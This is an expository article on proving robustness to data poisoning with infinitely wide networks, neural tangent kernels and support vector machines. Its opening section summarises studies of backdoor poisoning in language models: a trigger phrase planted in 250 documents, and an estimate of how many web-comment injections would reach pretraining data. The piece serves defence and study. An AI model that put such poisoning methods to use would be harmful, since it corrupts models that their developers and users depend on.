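# Certifying robustness to data poisoning with infinitely wide neural networks

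## Data poisoning, certificates and why training is the hard part

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data to change its predictions. A certificate against poisoning is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget, such as five altered labels, changes a given prediction. Such proofs are hard to obtain for neural networks because the training data affect every weight through a long and irregular computation. Since 2024, a group of researchers centred on the Technical University of Munich has avoided part of this difficulty by studying networks with infinitely wide layers. Under suitable conditions, training such a network amounts to fitting a support vector machine or a kernel regression, which are much older and simpler methods. Researchers can compute how tampered data affect these methods, and for some attacks they can do so exactly.

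An early case from outside the laboratory comes from webmail, where providers ask users to vote on whether a message is spam. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, reported that spammers had begun using bots on large numbers of compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. For a filter that learns from the votes, each false vote is a wrong training label, though the message itself is unchanged. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists others who could corrupt labels: an employee of a data provider who can edit the label fields, an attacker who controls some of the crowd workers, or anyone with access to the annotation software.

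A few wrong labels may be enough to compromise a model, and the usual checks may miss the damage. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), corrupting 48 training labels, 0.5% of the set, made a vehicle classifier mistake trucks for cars with a 95.7% success rate, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about three points.

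Poisoning a language model also takes surprisingly few examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training set. The AI company Anthropic, a partner in the study, cautioned that this behaviour was low-stakes and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set.

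Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that difficulty for an attacker who posts web comments, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They detected comments on 3.4% of crawled pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they injected, and 5.5% of those pages then survived filtering. Together, these rates give a success rate of about 0.13%, so inserting 250 poisoned documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. However, the injections were simulated, and the estimate rests on a single filtering pipeline. Later tuning on clean data also removed most of the effect in the larger models. At the highest dose, the increase in a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the attacker's favoured company shrank from 19.0 percentage points after pretraining to 2.6 after tuning.

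No exact certificate covers a model close to this size. The largest ones for neural networks cover image classifiers with tens of thousands of training labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) computed them in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*.

### Attacks and budgets

In a label flip, the attacker changes one training label but not the input. The attacker's budget is either a number of flips, r, or a share ε of the m training labels, rounded down. With 20 labels and ε = 0.05, the attacker can flip one label. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) found that the worst single flip reduced a graph convolutional network's accuracy by 50% on the Karate Club graph, a small social network often used as a test case. A graph convolutional network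 classifies each node of a graph partly from its neighbours' features.

Some poisoning attacks make bounded changes to the inputs and do not alter the labels. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) certifies robustness to a version in which the attacker controls a share ε of the data points and may move each of them by at most δ. A norm chosen in advance measures the distance, which may be the largest change to any single feature or the ordinary straight-line distance.

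In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later presents a test input that contains it, as with the trigger phrase above. Gosch and colleagues define the attack by what the attacker can change, which includes the test input as well as training inputs, again within δ. They do not need to describe the trigger, because the proof covers every pattern within that budget.

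An attacker who can insert or replace whole data points has more freedom than this, and certificates against such attacks often rely on a vote among many separately trained models. The word "poisoning" once had that narrower sense, and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) uses it only for injecting specially crafted points. None of these definitions limits what the attacker knows. A certificate covers every attack within the budget, including the one an attacker with full knowledge of the data, architecture and training settings would choose.

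### What a certificate proves

Defences without proofs, such as filters for suspicious labels, tend to stop existing attacks but fail against later ones. A certificate covers every attack within its budget, including future ones. For a test point t and a budget of r label flips, it proves that the model predicts the same class for t whether it trains on the clean labels or on any labelling that differs from them in at most r places. The certified radius of t is the largest r for which the proof succeeds.

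An exact certificate, also called "complete" in the verification literature, gives the true limit of robustness, so one more well-chosen flip would change the prediction. An incomplete certificate gives a safe underestimate. If it proves robustness up to three flips, the prediction may withstand only three, or it may withstand thirty. Both kinds are sound, meaning they never certify a prediction that an allowed attack could change. The difference between them matters most when comparing architectures. Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that incomplete certificates are looser for some models than for others, so two networks with different certified radii may be equally robust.

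Certified accuracy is the share of test points that are both classified correctly and proved robust. The certified ratio is the share proved robust, whether classified correctly or not. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test points right, and a certificate at a budget of five flips covers 60 of those 90 and 4 of the 10 mistakes. At five flips, the certified accuracy is 60% and the certified ratio is 64%. Because the ratio also counts mistakes, a poor classifier can have a high ratio if its errors are stable.

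Both figures depend on whether the attacker can choose a different attack for each test point. A sample-wise certificate allows this, because it considers the worst attack on each point separately. But developers usually train a model once and then use it on many inputs, so a real attacker has to commit to a single set of flips. A collective certificate allows one attack for the entire test set and counts how many predictions it can change together. For example, suppose there are ten test points, and each prediction can be changed by only one flip, which is different for each point. At a budget of one flip, the sample-wise certified ratio is zero, while the collective one is 90%, because each flip changes only one prediction. The sample-wise ratio is relevant to a defender worried about one particular input, but far too pessimistic for one worried about general damage.

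### A training run inside an optimisation problem

Write $y$ for the list of clean training labels and $\tilde{y}$ for the labels after the attack. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{\tilde{y},\,\theta}\; L_{\text{att}}(\theta,\tilde{y}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{y}\in A(y), \qquad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta',\tilde{y}).$$

Here $A(y)$ is the set of all labellings within the budget, $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the trained network, and $L$ is the training loss. The last condition requires $\theta$ to be a result of training on the tampered labels, that is, to have the lowest loss among all candidate parameters $\theta'$. Lower values of the attack objective $L_{\text{att}}$ are better for the attacker.

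For a single test point and two classes, one can define $L_{\text{att}}$ as the score of the network trained on $\tilde{y}$ times the sign of the clean network's score at that point. The sign of a network's score determines the class, so the prediction is unchanged as long as this product is positive. The smallest product over all allowed attacks is the worst-case margin, and the point is certified if that margin is positive. For attacks on inputs, the altered inputs replace $\tilde{y}$.

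This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation (the training) is a constraint inside another (the attack). Gosch and colleagues note that such problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. Bounding the minimum margin from one side can still help. If retraining the network on some allowed labelling gives a negative margin, that labelling is a working attack. A proof that the minimum is above zero is a certificate, even if the exact minimum is unknown.

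Certifying a trained network against altered test inputs is an older and better developed field, and even that problem is NP-hard. In that setting the weights are fixed and only the input is unknown. Under poisoning the weights are unknown too, because each candidate $\tilde{y}$ yields a different trained network, so each layer multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations.

The training constraint is also a rather idealised description of training in practice. The loss of a network with hidden layers is generally non-convex and can have many local minima. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, may end in one that depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data, and that minimum is not guaranteed to be the lowest. The same labels can therefore lead to different predictions on different runs, so a proof has to fix the starting weights or find a setting in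 which they no longer matter.

Trying every attack would avoid all this, but it is practical only with few labels and few flips. In most of their two-class experiments, Sabanayagam and colleagues used 10 labels per class. With 20 labels, one flip gives 20 cases, so 20 retrainings would check them all for one random start. A second flip adds 190 cases and a third another 1,140. With 100 labels, there are already 3.9 million sets of exactly four flips. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training labels, and changing 2% of them means 1,000 flips. The number of ways to choose those 1,000 labels has more than 2,100 digits, and the number of possible attacks is larger still because each label could be changed to any of nine wrong classes.

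Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) fixed the starting point of training in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They wrote an entire training run, including every gradient step, as constraints in one large optimisation problem, for one random seed and one order of the data. A solver can then search all attacks at once and prove which is the worst. The result is exact for that run and doesn't idealise training, but it takes a great deal of computation. Their models had only a single linear layer. On a synthetic set of 100 training points, the solver proved the optimum within its one-hour limit only for budgets below six flips. For larger budgets it still returned a valid bound, which gives an incomplete certificate. They also tried exhaustive retraining, which could prove optimality only up to budgets of about four.

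### Kernels, support vector machines and the wide-network route

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number, which can be interpreted as their similarity. Formally, it is an inner product $\langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x')\rangle$, where $\Phi$ maps each input to a possibly infinite list of features. Kernel methods need only the inner products, so they don't have to compute the features explicitly.

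A support vector machine (SVM) classifies a new point t by a weighted vote of the training points. With labels of +1 and −1, its score is

$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where $Q_{ti}$ is the kernel value between t and training point i, and the dual variable $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training gives to point i. Suppose that three training points with labels +1, +1 and −1 have kernel values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 with t, and that each has weight 1. The score is 0.7 and the class is positive. A flip of the second label lowers the score to 0.1, which leaves the class unchanged, while a flip of the first lowers it to −1.1. That calculation holds the weights still. In general, retraining on the flipped labels also changes the $\alpha_i$, which is why the inner problem does not simply go away.

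Training an SVM means minimising the soft-margin loss, which has two parts. The first is the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-y_i p_i)$ for each training point, where $p_i$ is the point's score. It is zero once the point is on the correct side by a sufficient margin. The second part penalises large weights on the features. A constant C sets the balance between the two and caps every $\alpha_i$, so a smaller C means stronger regularisation and less influence for any one label. The SVMs in this line of work have no bias term, the constant that textbook versions add to the score. The most important property for certification is that the problem is convex. Every local minimum is a global one, and the trained classifier depends on the data, the kernel and C, not on where training starts.

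As a network's hidden layers grow infinitely wide, and given suitable random starting weights, training on the soft-margin loss produces the same classifier as an SVM with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which compares two inputs through the network's parameter gradients. This kernel can be computed from the architecture and the inputs without training the network. The non-convex inner problem then becomes a convex one with a known kernel, and its optimality conditions, a list of equations and inequalities, can replace it without loss. The method suits label flips well because the kernel depends only on the inputs and so stays the same under attack. Altered inputs change the kernel, so Gosch and colleagues used bounds on its entries, which made their certificate incomplete. With a regularised squared-error loss instead of the soft-margin loss, training becomes equivalent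 to kernel regression, where the score is a fixed linear function of the labels. A network of finite width follows its kernel counterpart only approximately, with high probability and with an error that shrinks as the width grows.

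## Computing the kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network

The SVM that stands in for a wide network needs a value of the neural tangent kernel for every pair of inputs. For a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ and two inputs $x$ and $x'$, that value is

$$Q(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_\theta\,\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x),\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\rangle .$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$ contains the derivative of the output at $x$ with respect to each weight, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ averages over the random starting weights. A small gradient step on the example $x'$ changes each weight in proportion to its derivative at $x'$. To a first approximation, the output at $x$ then changes in proportion to the inner product of the gradients at $x$ and $x'$. If the kernel value is large, training on $x'$ changes the prediction at $x$ a lot, and so does a false label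 on $x'$.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, with suitable scaling, the inner product does not depend on the random draw of the weights when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. The inner product also stays constant during training, which makes it possible to replace the network with an SVM. Its limiting value has an explicit formula.

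### One hidden layer

Take a fully connected network with $k$ hidden units and a single output:

$$f(x)=\sqrt{\frac{c}{k}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

The vector $w_j$ holds the weights into unit $j$, $a_j$ is the weight from that unit to the output, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. All weights start as independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has no bias terms, and training adjusts both layers. A sum of $k$ independent random terms has a typical size of $\sqrt{k}$, so the factor $1/\sqrt{k}$ keeps the output from growing with the width. The constant $c$ offsets the average shrinkage that the activation causes. It equals 1 without a non-linearity and 2 for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which sets half of its inputs to zero on average.

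The calculation is easiest without a non-linearity, so that $\sigma(z)=z$. The derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$ is then $w_j\cdot x/\sqrt{k}$, and the derivative with respect to $w_j$ is $a_j x/\sqrt{k}$. Multiplying the derivatives at $x$ by those at $x'$ and adding over all the weights gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(w_j\cdot x)(w_j\cdot x')\;+\;\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j^2\Big)\,x\cdot x'.$$

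Both sums are averages of $k$ independent random terms, so by the law of large numbers they approach the means of those terms as $k$ grows. The mean of $(w_j\cdot x)(w_j\cdot x')$ is $x\cdot x'$, because the entries of $w_j$ are independent with variance 1, and the mean of $a_j^2$ is 1. The kernel is therefore $2\,x\cdot x'$, and an SVM that uses it is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin.

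With ReLU, the derivative of the activation is 1 if a unit is active (has a positive input) and 0 if not. The same calculation gives

$$\frac{2}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x')\;+\;\Big(\frac{2}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j^2\,\mathbf{1}[w_j\cdot x>0 \text{ and } w_j\cdot x'>0]\Big)\,x\cdot x',$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when unit $j$ is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise.

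Suppose that both inputs have length 1, with an angle $\varphi$ between them, and write $u=\cos\varphi$. The limit of the bracket is twice the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs. Only the part of $w_j$ that lies in the plane of $x$ and $x'$ affects this, and that part is equally likely to point in any direction. Each input activates the unit for half of the circle of directions. The two half circles overlap in an arc of $\pi-\varphi$ out of $2\pi$, so the bracket approaches

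$$\kappa_0(u)=\frac{\pi-\arccos u}{\pi}.$$

Averaging the product of the two activations over the same arc gives the limit of the other sum:

$$\kappa_1(u)=\frac{u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}}{\pi}.$$

The kernel is $Q=u\,\kappa_0(u)+\kappa_1(u)$. The term $u\,\kappa_0(u)$ comes from training the hidden layer's weights, and $\kappa_1(u)$ comes from training the output weights. The table gives both terms for a range of angles, along with the kernel of the network without a non-linearity.

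| Angle | $u$ | Hidden-layer part $u\,\kappa_0(u)$ | Output-layer part $\kappa_1(u)$ | ReLU kernel | Kernel without non-linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.722 | 0.881 | 1.603 | 1.732 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.609 | 0.942 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | −0.167 | 0.109 | −0.058 | −1 |
| 150° | −0.866 | −0.144 | 0.015 | −0.130 | −1.732 |
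| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The kernels with and without the ReLU are close at small angles but very different at large ones. No ReLU unit is active on both of two opposite inputs, so their gradients are orthogonal and a small training step on one leaves the prediction at the other unchanged. Without a non-linearity, the same step would change the two predictions by equal amounts in opposite directions. The ReLU kernel therefore limits the effect of a false label on test points at large angles from the mislabeled point. If a training point has a dual variable of 1, and the dual variables stay fixed, flipping its label shifts the score of a test point 30° away by about 3.2 and that of a test point 120° away by about 0.12.

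### Deeper networks

Now let the network have $L$ hidden layers with widths $k_1,\dots,k_L$. Starting from $g^{(0)}(x)=x$, each layer computes

$$z^{(h)}(x)=W^{(h)}g^{(h-1)}(x),\qquad g^{(h)}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{c}{k_h}}\;\sigma\big(z^{(h)}(x)\big),$$

and the output is $f(x)=W^{(L+1)}g^{(L)}(x)$. All entries of the weight matrices $W^{(h)}$ again start as standard Gaussian draws.

The averaging argument works one layer at a time. Suppose that the outputs of layer $h$ are given. Each unit in the next layer adds them up with fresh Gaussian weights, so its values at $x$ and $x'$ are a pair of Gaussian variables with covariance

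$$\langle g^{(h)}(x),g^{(h)}(x')\rangle=\frac{c}{k_h}\sum_{j=1}^{k_h}\sigma\big(z^{(h)}_j(x)\big)\,\sigma\big(z^{(h)}_j(x')\big).$$

This is an average over the units of layer $h$, and it approaches a fixed number as the layer widens. The units of the next layer then behave like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with a known covariance, so the same argument applies to the layer after that. For any two inputs, the calculation at each layer needs only three numbers from the previous one: a variance for each input and the covariance between them.

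This gives a recursion for the covariance. It starts from $\Sigma^{(0)}(x,x')=x\cdot x'$ and continues with

$$\Sigma^{(h)}(x,x')=c\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(s)\,\sigma(s')],\qquad \dot\Sigma^{(h)}(x,x')=c\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(s)\,\sigma'(s')].$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are Gaussian variables with mean 0, variances $\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x,x)$ and $\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x',x')$, and covariance $\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x,x')$. The function $\sigma'$ is the derivative of the activation.

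The quantity $\dot\Sigma^{(h)}$ is needed for the gradients. The gradient with respect to one layer's weights is the product of the signal entering the layer and the sensitivity of the network's output to that layer's units. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore the inner product of the signals times the inner product of the sensitivities. The inner product of the signals approaches $\Sigma^{(h-1)}$. Backpropagation computes the sensitivities, and each hidden layer it passes through multiplies their inner product by that layer's $\dot\Sigma$.

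One step in this argument needs care because the forward and backward calculations share weights and so are not independent. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for ReLU networks, replacing the weights in the backward calculation with a fresh random copy does not change the limit. The proof requires only that the narrowest hidden layer be wide enough, and it gives an explicit bound, whereas Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler had let the layers become infinitely wide one after another.

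Adding up the contributions of all the layers gives the recursion for the NTK:

$$\Theta^{(0)}=\Sigma^{(0)},\qquad \Theta^{(h)}=\Theta^{(h-1)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(h)}+\Sigma^{(h)},\qquad Q=\Theta^{(L)}.$$

For ReLU, the averages have the closed forms derived above. Let $\rho$ be the covariance $\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x,x')$ divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Then

$$\dot\Sigma^{(h)}=\kappa_0(\rho),\qquad \Sigma^{(h)}=\sqrt{\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x,x)\,\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x',x')}\;\kappa_1(\rho).$$

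With $c=2$, the variance of each input stays equal to its squared length at every layer. Computing a kernel value therefore takes one inner product of the inputs and a few operations per layer. For nearly identical inputs, rounding errors can push $\rho$ slightly above 1, where the arccosine is undefined. Clipping $\rho$ to the range from −1 to 1 avoids this problem.

For two unit-length inputs at right angles, both $\Sigma^{(1)}$ and $\Theta^{(1)}$ are 0.318 after one hidden layer, as in the table. For a second hidden layer, $\kappa_0(0.318)=0.603$ and $\kappa_1(0.318)=0.494$, so the kernel is $0.318\times0.603+0.494=0.686$. For two identical inputs, the kernel with two hidden layers is 3.

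### The Gaussian process kernel

The covariance $\Sigma^{(L)}$ is itself a kernel. It is the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ of an untrained, infinitely wide network with random weights. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, and a random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Radford Neal derived this result for one hidden layer in 1994, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri et al., 2017) extended it to deep networks.

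The kernel $\Sigma^{(L)}$ describes a network in which only the output layer is trained. The hidden layers keep their random starting weights, so the gradient contains only the derivatives with respect to the output weights, and the inner product of two such gradients approaches $\Sigma^{(L)}$ as the width grows. Training the output layer with a squared-error loss is then kernel regression with $\Sigma^{(L)}$.

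The same kernel also appears in Bayesian inference, which involves no gradient descent at all. The random network serves as a prior distribution over functions, and the training labels update it. If the labels contain Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, the average prediction at a test point $t$ is

$$\bar f(t)=K_t\,(K+s^2 I)^{-1}y,$$

where $K$ holds the values of $\Sigma^{(L)}$ between training points, $K_t$ holds those between $t$ and the training points, $I$ is the identity matrix and $y$ is the list of labels.

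The NTK is the Gaussian process kernel plus the term $\Theta^{(L-1)}\dot\Sigma^{(L)}$, which accounts for training the hidden layers. For the one-layer ReLU network, the output-layer column of the table gives the Gaussian process kernel. It equals the NTK at 90° and 180°, is half as large at 0°, and has the opposite sign at 120°. At 120°, a small training step on one input would move the prediction at the other in one direction if the hidden layer is frozen and in the opposite direction if every layer is trained.

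A certificate therefore has to use the kernel that matches how the network is trained. The integer program of Sabanayagam and colleagues is valid for an SVM with any kernel, including $\Sigma^{(L)}$, but with that kernel the certificate would hold for a network whose hidden layers were not trained.

### Depth, activation and scaling

Each of the user's design choices changes the kernel, and with it the model that the certificate covers.

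Each ReLU layer raises the correlation between two different inputs, because $\kappa_1(\rho)$ is greater than $\rho$ for any $\rho$ below 1. For orthogonal inputs, the correlation is 0.318 after one hidden layer, 0.494 after two and 0.605 after three. As depth increases without limit, all correlations approach 1 and the Gaussian process kernel can no longer distinguish inputs by direction, a degeneracy that Lee and colleagues trace to earlier work on composed kernels. The NTK changes more slowly. For the same orthogonal inputs, it is 16%, 23% and 27% of its value for identical inputs at these depths. Without a non-linearity, $L$ hidden layers give a kernel of $(L+1)\,x\cdot x'$, so depth only rescales it. Gosch and colleagues used one hidden layer in their main experiments and tested two and four in supplementary ones.

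The activation function can affect robustness as well as accuracy. On the Karate Club graph, Sabanayagam and colleagues found that a graph convolutional network withstood the worst single label flip much better once they removed its ReLU. This result comes from one small graph, and they also found that the ranking of architectures depends heavily on the data.

Input length also affects the kernel. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies its kernel values with all other inputs by the same number. Doubling a training point's length therefore doubles its influence on every test score if its dual variable stays the same. Scaling all inputs to length 1 removes this effect but discards any information in the length, such as the overall brightness of an image. Normalisation also has a theoretical advantage. Jacot and colleagues proved that, for networks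 with bias terms and at least one hidden layer, the NTK is positive definite on unit-length inputs if the activation is not a polynomial and satisfies a mild smoothness condition. The kernel matrix of any set of distinct training points is then invertible. The kernel $2\,x\cdot x'$ lacks this property because its matrix is singular whenever there are more training points than input features.

In a ReLU network without biases, changing the constant $c$ multiplies the whole kernel by a single factor. For an SVM, this has the same effect on the scores as multiplying the regularisation constant C by that factor. For example, a one-hidden-layer network with $c=2$ and C = 0.01 gives the same classifier as one with $c=1$ and C = 0.02. A reported value of C is therefore hard to interpret without the kernel's scaling, and comparing certificates from different papers requires checking both.

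Biases change the shape of the kernel. The fully connected network of Gosch and colleagues has a bias in its hidden layer, which replaces $x\cdot x'$ with $x\cdot x'+1$ at the start of the recursion. For unit-length inputs, the kernel is 4 when the angle between them is 0° and 0.637 when it is 180°, so opposite inputs influence each other.

Many implementations leave the factor $1/\sqrt{k}$ out of the formula and instead draw the weights with variance $1/k$. This gives the same distribution of random functions at initialization, but the derivatives with respect to the weights are larger by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so the inner product of the gradients grows without bound as the width increases. A smaller learning rate can compensate. Jacot and colleagues report that their network, trained at a learning rate of 1.0, behaves much like a conventional one of width 100 trained at 0.01. The main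 text of Gosch and colleagues describes weights with variance 1/width, but their derivation of the kernels uses standard Gaussian weights and an explicit scaling factor.

### Cost, software and other architectures

For $m$ training points, the kernel matrix has $m^2$ entries, about half of them distinct because the matrix is symmetric. With $d$ input features and $L$ hidden ReLU layers, computing it takes a number of operations proportional to $m^2(d+L)$. For the 20 labelled points in many of the published certificates, the matrix has 400 entries and takes almost no time to compute. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it has 2.5 billion entries, which fill 20 gigabytes at the usual eight bytes each, or 10 gigabytes at four. Each test point needs another $m$ values, but a program can compute these in batches and discard them. Lee and colleagues found that computing the kernel usually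 took less time than solving the linear system that follows, for which standard methods need a number of operations proportional to $m^3$.

If the Gaussian average for an activation has no closed form, it has to be computed by numerical integration. Doing this separately for every pair of points and every layer is very slow. With a grid of 500 values for each of the two Gaussian variables, each average would take 250,000 evaluations. Lee and colleagues avoided the repetition by first scaling all inputs to the same length. This makes the two variances equal, so the average depends only on a variance and a correlation. They computed it once for a grid of these two quantities and interpolated to get every kernel value, so the amount of integration does not depend on the number of training points.

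*Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a Python library that saves users from programming the recursions themselves. The user specifies an architecture once and can then run it as an ordinary finite network or in its infinite-width limit. The library supports Bayesian inference and gradient descent with the NTK, and it can spread the computation over several processors. Sabanayagam and colleagues have also published the code for their certificates.

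One shortcut is to approximate the kernel with the inner products of gradients from a single random network of moderate width. Arora and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks of 128 channels on the aeroplane and car images from CIFAR-10. At a depth of 11 layers and without pooling, the exact kernel classified 93.05% of test images correctly, compared with a median of 87.80% for the approximate kernels. A certificate based on such an approximation would apply to a different and, in this case, less accurate classifier.

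Convolutional and graph networks have similar kernels, but their recursions must also account for connections within an image or a graph. For convolutional networks, Arora and colleagues track the covariance between every position in one image and every position in the other, and sum over the patches that each filter covers. With images of $P\times Q$ pixels, the computing time is proportional to $m^2P^2Q^2L$. For CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images, each pair of images has about a million position pairs at every layer. They still computed the exact kernel for the whole dataset. Their best kernel reached 77.43% accuracy, compared with 82.92% for the corresponding finite network, which has 11 layers and averages over all positions before the output. In a graph convolutional network, each layer mixes the features of neighbouring nodes through a matrix $S$ that encodes the graph. With node features $X$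 and one hidden layer, the recursion starts from $\Sigma=SXX^{\top}S^{\top}$, and the kernel is $S(\Sigma\odot\dot E)S^{\top}+SES^{\top}$, where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry and $E$ and $\dot E$ hold the ReLU averages that involve $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_0$. The kernel value for two nodes therefore also depends on their neighbours' features, so the computation has to include unlabelled nodes, although the SVM trains only on labelled ones.

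## Replacing training with a support vector machine or kernel regression

The kernel matrix describes how one small gradient step changes a network's predictions. A kernel method can replace training only if the same matrix describes every step from the random starting weights to the end of training. This holds in the infinite-width limit as long as the weights stay close to where they started. Some common forms of regularisation break that condition, including the one in the published proof for support vector machines.

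### Why the kernel stays constant

In a one-hidden-layer network without a non-linearity, $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_j a_j\,(w_j\cdot x)$, each weight starts with a typical size of 1, and the derivative of the output with respect to it is of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. If training moves every weight by about $1/\sqrt{k}$ in a helpful direction, each of the $k$ units changes the output by about $1/k$. Together they change it by an amount of order 1, which is enough to fit labels of +1 and −1. The kernel is an average over units of products such as $(w_j\cdot x)(w_j\cdot x')$, so it changes by at most order $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 10,000 hidden units, each weight moves by about 1% of its size and the kernel changes by a similar proportion or less, while the predictions can change completely. The weight vector as a whole moves a distance of order 1, although its length is of order $\sqrt{k}$.

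For deep networks, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, rely on an earlier theorem by Liu, Zhu and Belkin about the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Within any fixed distance R of the starting weights, the norm of the Hessian tends to zero as the narrowest hidden layer widens. The gradient is then the same everywhere in that region, and the network is a linear function of its weights:

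$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\langle\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x),\,\theta-\theta_0\rangle .$$

Researchers call training in this region lazy. It has a cost, because hidden layers that barely change cannot learn new features of the data.

The simplest version of training to analyse is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $\tau$ be the training time and $\ell'$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$ follows

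$$\frac{d f_\tau(x)}{d\tau}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell'\big(f_\tau(x_i),y_i\big)\,Q(x,x_i).$$

This equation holds for any network if $Q$ is the kernel at time $\tau$. When $Q$ is constant, the equation no longer depends on the weights, and the outputs on the training points determine everything else.

### Squared loss and the leftover random function

Suppose that the loss is $\frac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, and write $F_\tau$ for the list of outputs on the training points. The equation becomes $dF_\tau/d\tau=-Q(F_\tau-y)$, with the solution $F_\tau=y+e^{-Q\tau}(F_0-y)$. If $Q$ is invertible, the network ends up fitting every label exactly. At a test point $t$, with $Q_t$ for the row of kernel values between $t$ and the training points, the final output is

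$$f_\infty(t)=Q_tQ^{-1}y+\big(f_0(t)-Q_tQ^{-1}F_0\big).$$

The first term is ordinary kernel regression. The bracketed term comes from the random starting weights. It doesn't vanish as the width grows, because an infinitely wide random network is a Gaussian process whose outputs have a typical size of 1.

The bracketed term can easily change the predicted class. Suppose a network has one hidden ReLU layer, and there is one training point with label +1 and a test point 60° away, both of length 1. The kernel is 2 for the training point with itself and 0.942 between the two points, so kernel regression gives the test point a score of 0.471. The bracketed term has mean 0 and, from the Gaussian process kernel, a standard deviation of about 0.80. About 28% of infinitely wide networks would therefore put the test point in the negative class, although kernel regression puts it in the positive one.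 The bracketed term does not depend on the labels, so a label flip changes the score by the same amount in every network. But the score's distance to the decision boundary differs between networks, so the number of flips needed to cross it differs too.

One way to remove the leftover is to centre the output by subtracting that of a frozen copy of the starting network, both in training and in use. This doesn't change the gradients, so the kernel stays the same. Another is to combine two copies of a network with the same starting weights into a single model whose output is their difference divided by $\sqrt2$. This model starts at zero for every input and has the same kernel as one copy. Setting the output weights to zero also makes the starting output zero, but it changes the kernel. No gradient reaches the hidden layers at the start, and their contribution to the kernel stays negligible in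 the infinite-width limit, which leaves the Gaussian process kernel instead of the NTK.

Averaging over independently trained networks also works for the squared loss, because the leftover has mean zero. In the example, averaging over 100 networks reduces the leftover's standard deviation to 0.08. Averaging is not guaranteed to work for the hinge loss, because the final output is not a linear function of the initial output.

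Regularisation may or may not help, depending on what it penalises. Clerico and Guedj (2023), in *A note on regularised NTK dynamics with an application to PAC-Bayesian training*, add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance of all weights from their starting values. They prove that the kernel stays constant in the infinite-width limit and that the penalty adds the term $-\lambda(f_\tau-f_0)$ to the dynamics. With the squared loss summed over the training points, the final output is

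$$f_\infty(t)=f_0(t)+Q_t(Q+\lambda I)^{-1}(y-F_0).$$

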